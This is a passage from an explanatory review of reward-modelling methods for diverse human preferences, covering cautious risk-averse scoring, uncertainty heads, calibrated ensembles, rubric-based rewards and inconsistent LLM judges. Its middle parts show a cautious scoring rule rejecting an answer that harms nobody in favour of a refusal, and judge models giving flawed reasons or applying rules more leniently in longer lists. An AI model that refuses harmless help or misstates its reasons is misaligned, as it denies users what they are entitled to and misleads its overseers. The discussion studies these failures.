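To choose between answers, they replace each answer's average value with a cautious estimate that its value should exceed 99% of the time. If the values follow a bell curve, this estimate is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. A helpful but harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 gets −1.5. A refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets 0.3, so they choose the refusal.

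On the jailbreak test, the version with evenly spaced values scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was two percentage points lower, at 66.2%. The improvement came entirely from the cautious rule, because the same model scored the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of pairs when the researchers used its average values. The test counts the safe answer as correct for everyone, so it measures caution and not how well the model represents different tastes.

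Caution can also hurt a minority. Suppose A has a value of 1 for 80% of users and 0 for the rest, while B has a value of 10 for the other 20% and 0 for the majority. B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and A has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The bell-curve rule gives B −7.3 and A −0.1, so it rejects B, even though B harms nobody. A bell curve can't distinguish a large benefit to a few people from a large harm to a few, so the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant could lose out again.

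A wide spread of scores may mean that people want different things or that the model has too little evidence. Zhou and colleagues try to separate the two by letting different heads represent different tastes and giving each head a standard deviation for its uncertainty. A gap between two answers' scores counts for less when the head is uncertain. With a two-point gap, the probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred is 88% if both standard deviations are zero, but 73% if both are 2.

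The full system was correct on 79.1% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, averaged over five attributes, compared with 76.3% for a single score. On the nine conflicting criteria that Shen and colleagues used, it reached 83.2%, compared with 65.9%. Most of the second gain doesn't depend on modelling uncertainty, since Shen and colleagues' mixture of ordinary scores already reached 82.2%. Both mixtures also learned from examples labelled with their context, which the single score didn't have. The HelpSteer2 test uses pooled ratings, and the other test has one correct choice per criterion, so neither measures whether the system can predict how people disagree.

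The evidence that the standard deviations represent uncertainty is mixed. On average, they were 25% higher on RewardBench, which was new to the system, than on HelpSteer2. But Zhou and colleagues also show mathematically that the standard deviations rise when training comparisons conflict, which can happen because raters have different tastes.

Another weakness is that the final prediction sometimes compares one answer's score from the humour head with the other answer's score from the safety head. Training fits each head only to the gaps between its own scores, so adding 10 to every humour score would fit the data equally well but would change these mixed comparisons.

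### Reward models that vote like people

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues train several complete reward models and give each a weight. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the reward models that score A higher should together have 60% of the total weight. An ensemble that achieves this for every pair of answers is pairwise calibrated.

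In the earlier example with three answers, two reward models reproduce every vote share exactly if one ranks the answers as the journalists do, with a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them as the students do, with a weight of 0.4. The developer needs the vote shares but doesn't need to know who the raters are.

Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for one request. An approximately calibrated ensemble can be small, because the number of reward models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. In practice, they train the models one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones and readjusting the weights. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the vote shares on new requests better than any single model could, and going beyond about six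 models brought little further gain.

This test uses vote shares instead of pooled labels, so it is more relevant to disagreement than an accuracy score. But the limit for a single model assumes that the model casts one all-or-nothing vote per pair, so its squared error on a pair that splits 60–40 is at least 0.16. A Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.41 predicts 60% and has no error on that pair, so the limit doesn't apply to a single model's predicted probabilities. In one of the datasets, the raters were themselves models.

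Populations with different preferences can produce the same pairwise vote shares. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, so every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half rank them B, C, A and half rank them A, C, B. B is nobody's favourite in the first population and half the people's favourite in the second, but no one could distinguish the two populations from pairwise votes, however many they collected. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim for any ensemble of reward models that matches the votes. A reward model fitted to leftover errors may not represent the views of any actual group.

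To use the ensemble, a developer trains one chatbot on each reward model. A user can see all the chatbots' answers, pick the chatbot that suits them, or receive an answer from one chosen at random according to the weights. With two possible answers, this random choice can reproduce a 60–40 split in opinion. With more than two, matching the pairwise votes doesn't guarantee that each answer appears as often as people rank it first.

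### Criteria written for each request or comparison

Rubrics state the attributes in words. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) have GPT-5 write weighted criteria for each request before any answers exist. A judge gives an answer 1 for each criterion it meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets and 0 for the rest, and a program takes the weighted average. The reward combines this average with an overall rating from the judge and a score from code that checks explicit requirements such as word limits.

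A rubric for the p-value request might give a weight of 3 to "says what a p-value is", 2 to "includes an everyday example" and 2 to "gives a formal definition". A meets the first two criteria and B meets the first and third, so both score 5/7, or 0.71. Raising the example's weight would favour the journalist, and raising the definition's would favour the student. GPT-5 gets only the five-word request, and the rubric doesn't indicate which weight to raise, so the score is still context-free.

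In the Open Rubric System, by Jia and colleagues, a judge reads both answers before writing the criteria. It lists the differences between the answers, uses a general guideline to turn them into weighted criteria, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2, with the sign showing which answer is better. The weighted average of these scores gives the verdict.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts from comments that people wrote about answers. A language model extracts principles from these comments, each with a yes-or-no verdict, such as "clarity: yes". A reward model then learns to judge whether an answer satisfies a given principle, and its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Users can name the principle that matters, so answer A might score higher than answer B for "readability" but lower for "mathematical exactness".

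| Method | Test | Single score | With criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | RewardBench v2 | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | Average of four tests | 77.6% | 82.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | RM-Bench | 78.5% | 83.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | JudgeBench | 68.9% | 76.3% |

In Weng and colleagues' work, the single score is the judge's overall rating. The rubric alone did worse than that rating, at 77.0%, and the gain came from combining the two. In reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter model, the full reward raised the score on WritingBench, a writing test, from 50.4 to 59.3, while an ordinary reward model raised it to 58.7. The full reward had a larger advantage on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, where it raised the score from 57.1 to 69.2 while the ordinary reward model lowered it to 56.1.

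Jia and colleagues' figures in the table compare scorers built on the same 8-billion-parameter model, but their headline result, 89.4% against 84.3%, compares a 235-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The large judge was more accurate on RewardBench v2 when it saw the answers before writing the criteria (90.7%) than when it wrote them from the request alone (86.2%). When the team used the system as a training reward, the average over five tests was 71.3, compared with 68.4 for a single-score reward model. Nearly three-quarters of this difference came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades creative writing.

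Part of Wang and colleagues' gain came from extra information. They gave their reward model, but not the Bradley–Terry model, a principle suited to each category of test question. When they used "accuracy of information" as the principle for every category, their model's JudgeBench accuracy fell to 70.9%, only two points above the Bradley–Terry model's.

All these tests fix the right answers in advance, regardless of who is asking. Wang and colleagues note that RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test correctness. Their own training data leave out most individual opinions, because they kept a principle only if every rater of the answer had mentioned something similar. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Their additional test, PrincipleBench, covers qualities such as clarity and repetition, but includes only labels that all three annotators agreed on. Such tests can show that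 written criteria make a scorer more accurate, but they can't show that the criteria help it serve people who disagree.

### The return to one number

Training and selection both need a ranking, because reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO require a single reward for each answer and best-of-n selection requires a top answer. The weighted sum, the cautious estimate and the rubric average are all single numbers. Halpern and colleagues keep several reward models, but train each chatbot on only one of them. Zhou and colleagues keep the full distributions until the end, then use the probability that an answer beats a baseline as the reward. This did better on Arena-Hard than their weighted sum (3.75, 6.55 and 20.2 for the three models). They acknowledge, however, that the training method still reduces the distribution to one number.

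Methods presented as alternatives to scalar rewards can still give each answer a single score. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, say that their method doesn't require scalar rewards. A judge compares pairs of answers in both orders, and a consistent winner gets a positive reward and the loser a negative one. The program then adds a bonus for differing from other answers in the group, which produces one number per answer. The formula also favors shorter answers, because a winner twice as long as the shortest winner gets half the preference reward.

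The Open Rubric System's reward is also a number. During training, a judge compares each answer with one reference answer and writes new criteria for each comparison. One answer may earn a point for being more readable than the reference, and another for being more exact. The program treats these points as equal, although the judge has not compared the two answers with each other.

If the attribute weights are fixed, the final number is an ordinary context-free score, so it can't represent even one preference that reverses between contexts. If the weights vary with the context, a context-conditioned score could produce the same ranking. Splitting quality into attributes therefore doesn't let the final number represent any new rankings. It also doesn't help the editor who can't weigh readability against exactness.

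Defenders of these methods can reply that the benefit comes before the last step. A developer who finds a chatbot's explanations too technical can lower the weight on exactness without collecting new comparisons. Editing written principles can also improve accuracy. When Jia and colleagues replaced their first guideline with a refined one, keeping the same judge and prompt, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 90.7% on RewardBench v2 and from 74.6% to 82.3% on a set of Chinese preference data.

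Recorded disagreement can also let a chatbot do something other than choose between two answers. If an ensemble splits 60–40 between A and B, the chatbot can send both or ask what the explanation is for. If the split is 95–5, it can answer directly. An average can't support this choice because it doesn't show whether people disagree. Somebody has to set the threshold for asking, but users can see that rule and object to it.

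### How far to trust visible reasons

The reply works only if the visible parts determine the verdict. Zhou and colleagues trained their heads first and then named each one for what it did well, so a weight of 0.6 on the "humour" head may also reward something else. A judge's written reasons can be misleading too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' explanations with those of human raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed explanation for 26% of its correct choices, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%. In one example, a judge picks the better of two answers about the French Revolution but calls both factually correct, missing errors in the worse one. The rates may be too high, since a good reason would count as flawed if the human rater didn't mention it.

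Agreement within a panel can also mislead. If three of four judges are versions of the same model, a three-to-one vote may contain only two independent opinions. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

Written rules also leave room for interpretation. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in which five models applied an adapted version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude to 5,000 real situations. For 20 of the 56 rules in this version, the models disagreed in more than half of the situations. So a user who reads a rule may still not know what the judge will reward.

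A judge model may find that an answer breaks a rule when it checks that rule alone, but find no violation when it checks a larger set containing the same rule. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues reported this problem in November 2026 in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. In one case, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot says it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks, but doesn't mention seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this answer broke a rule against giving regulated advice. When it checked the answer against all 57 rules in a set drawn from OpenAI's published rules for its models, it found no major violations.

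In almost all the inconsistencies, the judge was more lenient when the rule was part of a larger set. They became more common as the set grew, for every model tested. Leniency isn't always a mistake, because one rule can reasonably limit another. For instance, a rule that no topic is off limits might justify a frank answer about melatonin. But in the melatonin case, the judge's quoted reasoning mentions only a possible "minor concern" about a missing disclaimer, not a conflicting rule.

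Adding rules to a rubric can change how strictly a judge applies the existing ones, even if their wording and weights stay the same. Liao and colleagues found that training the judge further and making the rules clearer improved consistency, while prompting for structured reasoning didn't reliably help. Checking each rule separately avoids the effect of a longer list, but 57 rules then require 57 judgements per answer, and the developer still has to decide what to do when two rules conflict.
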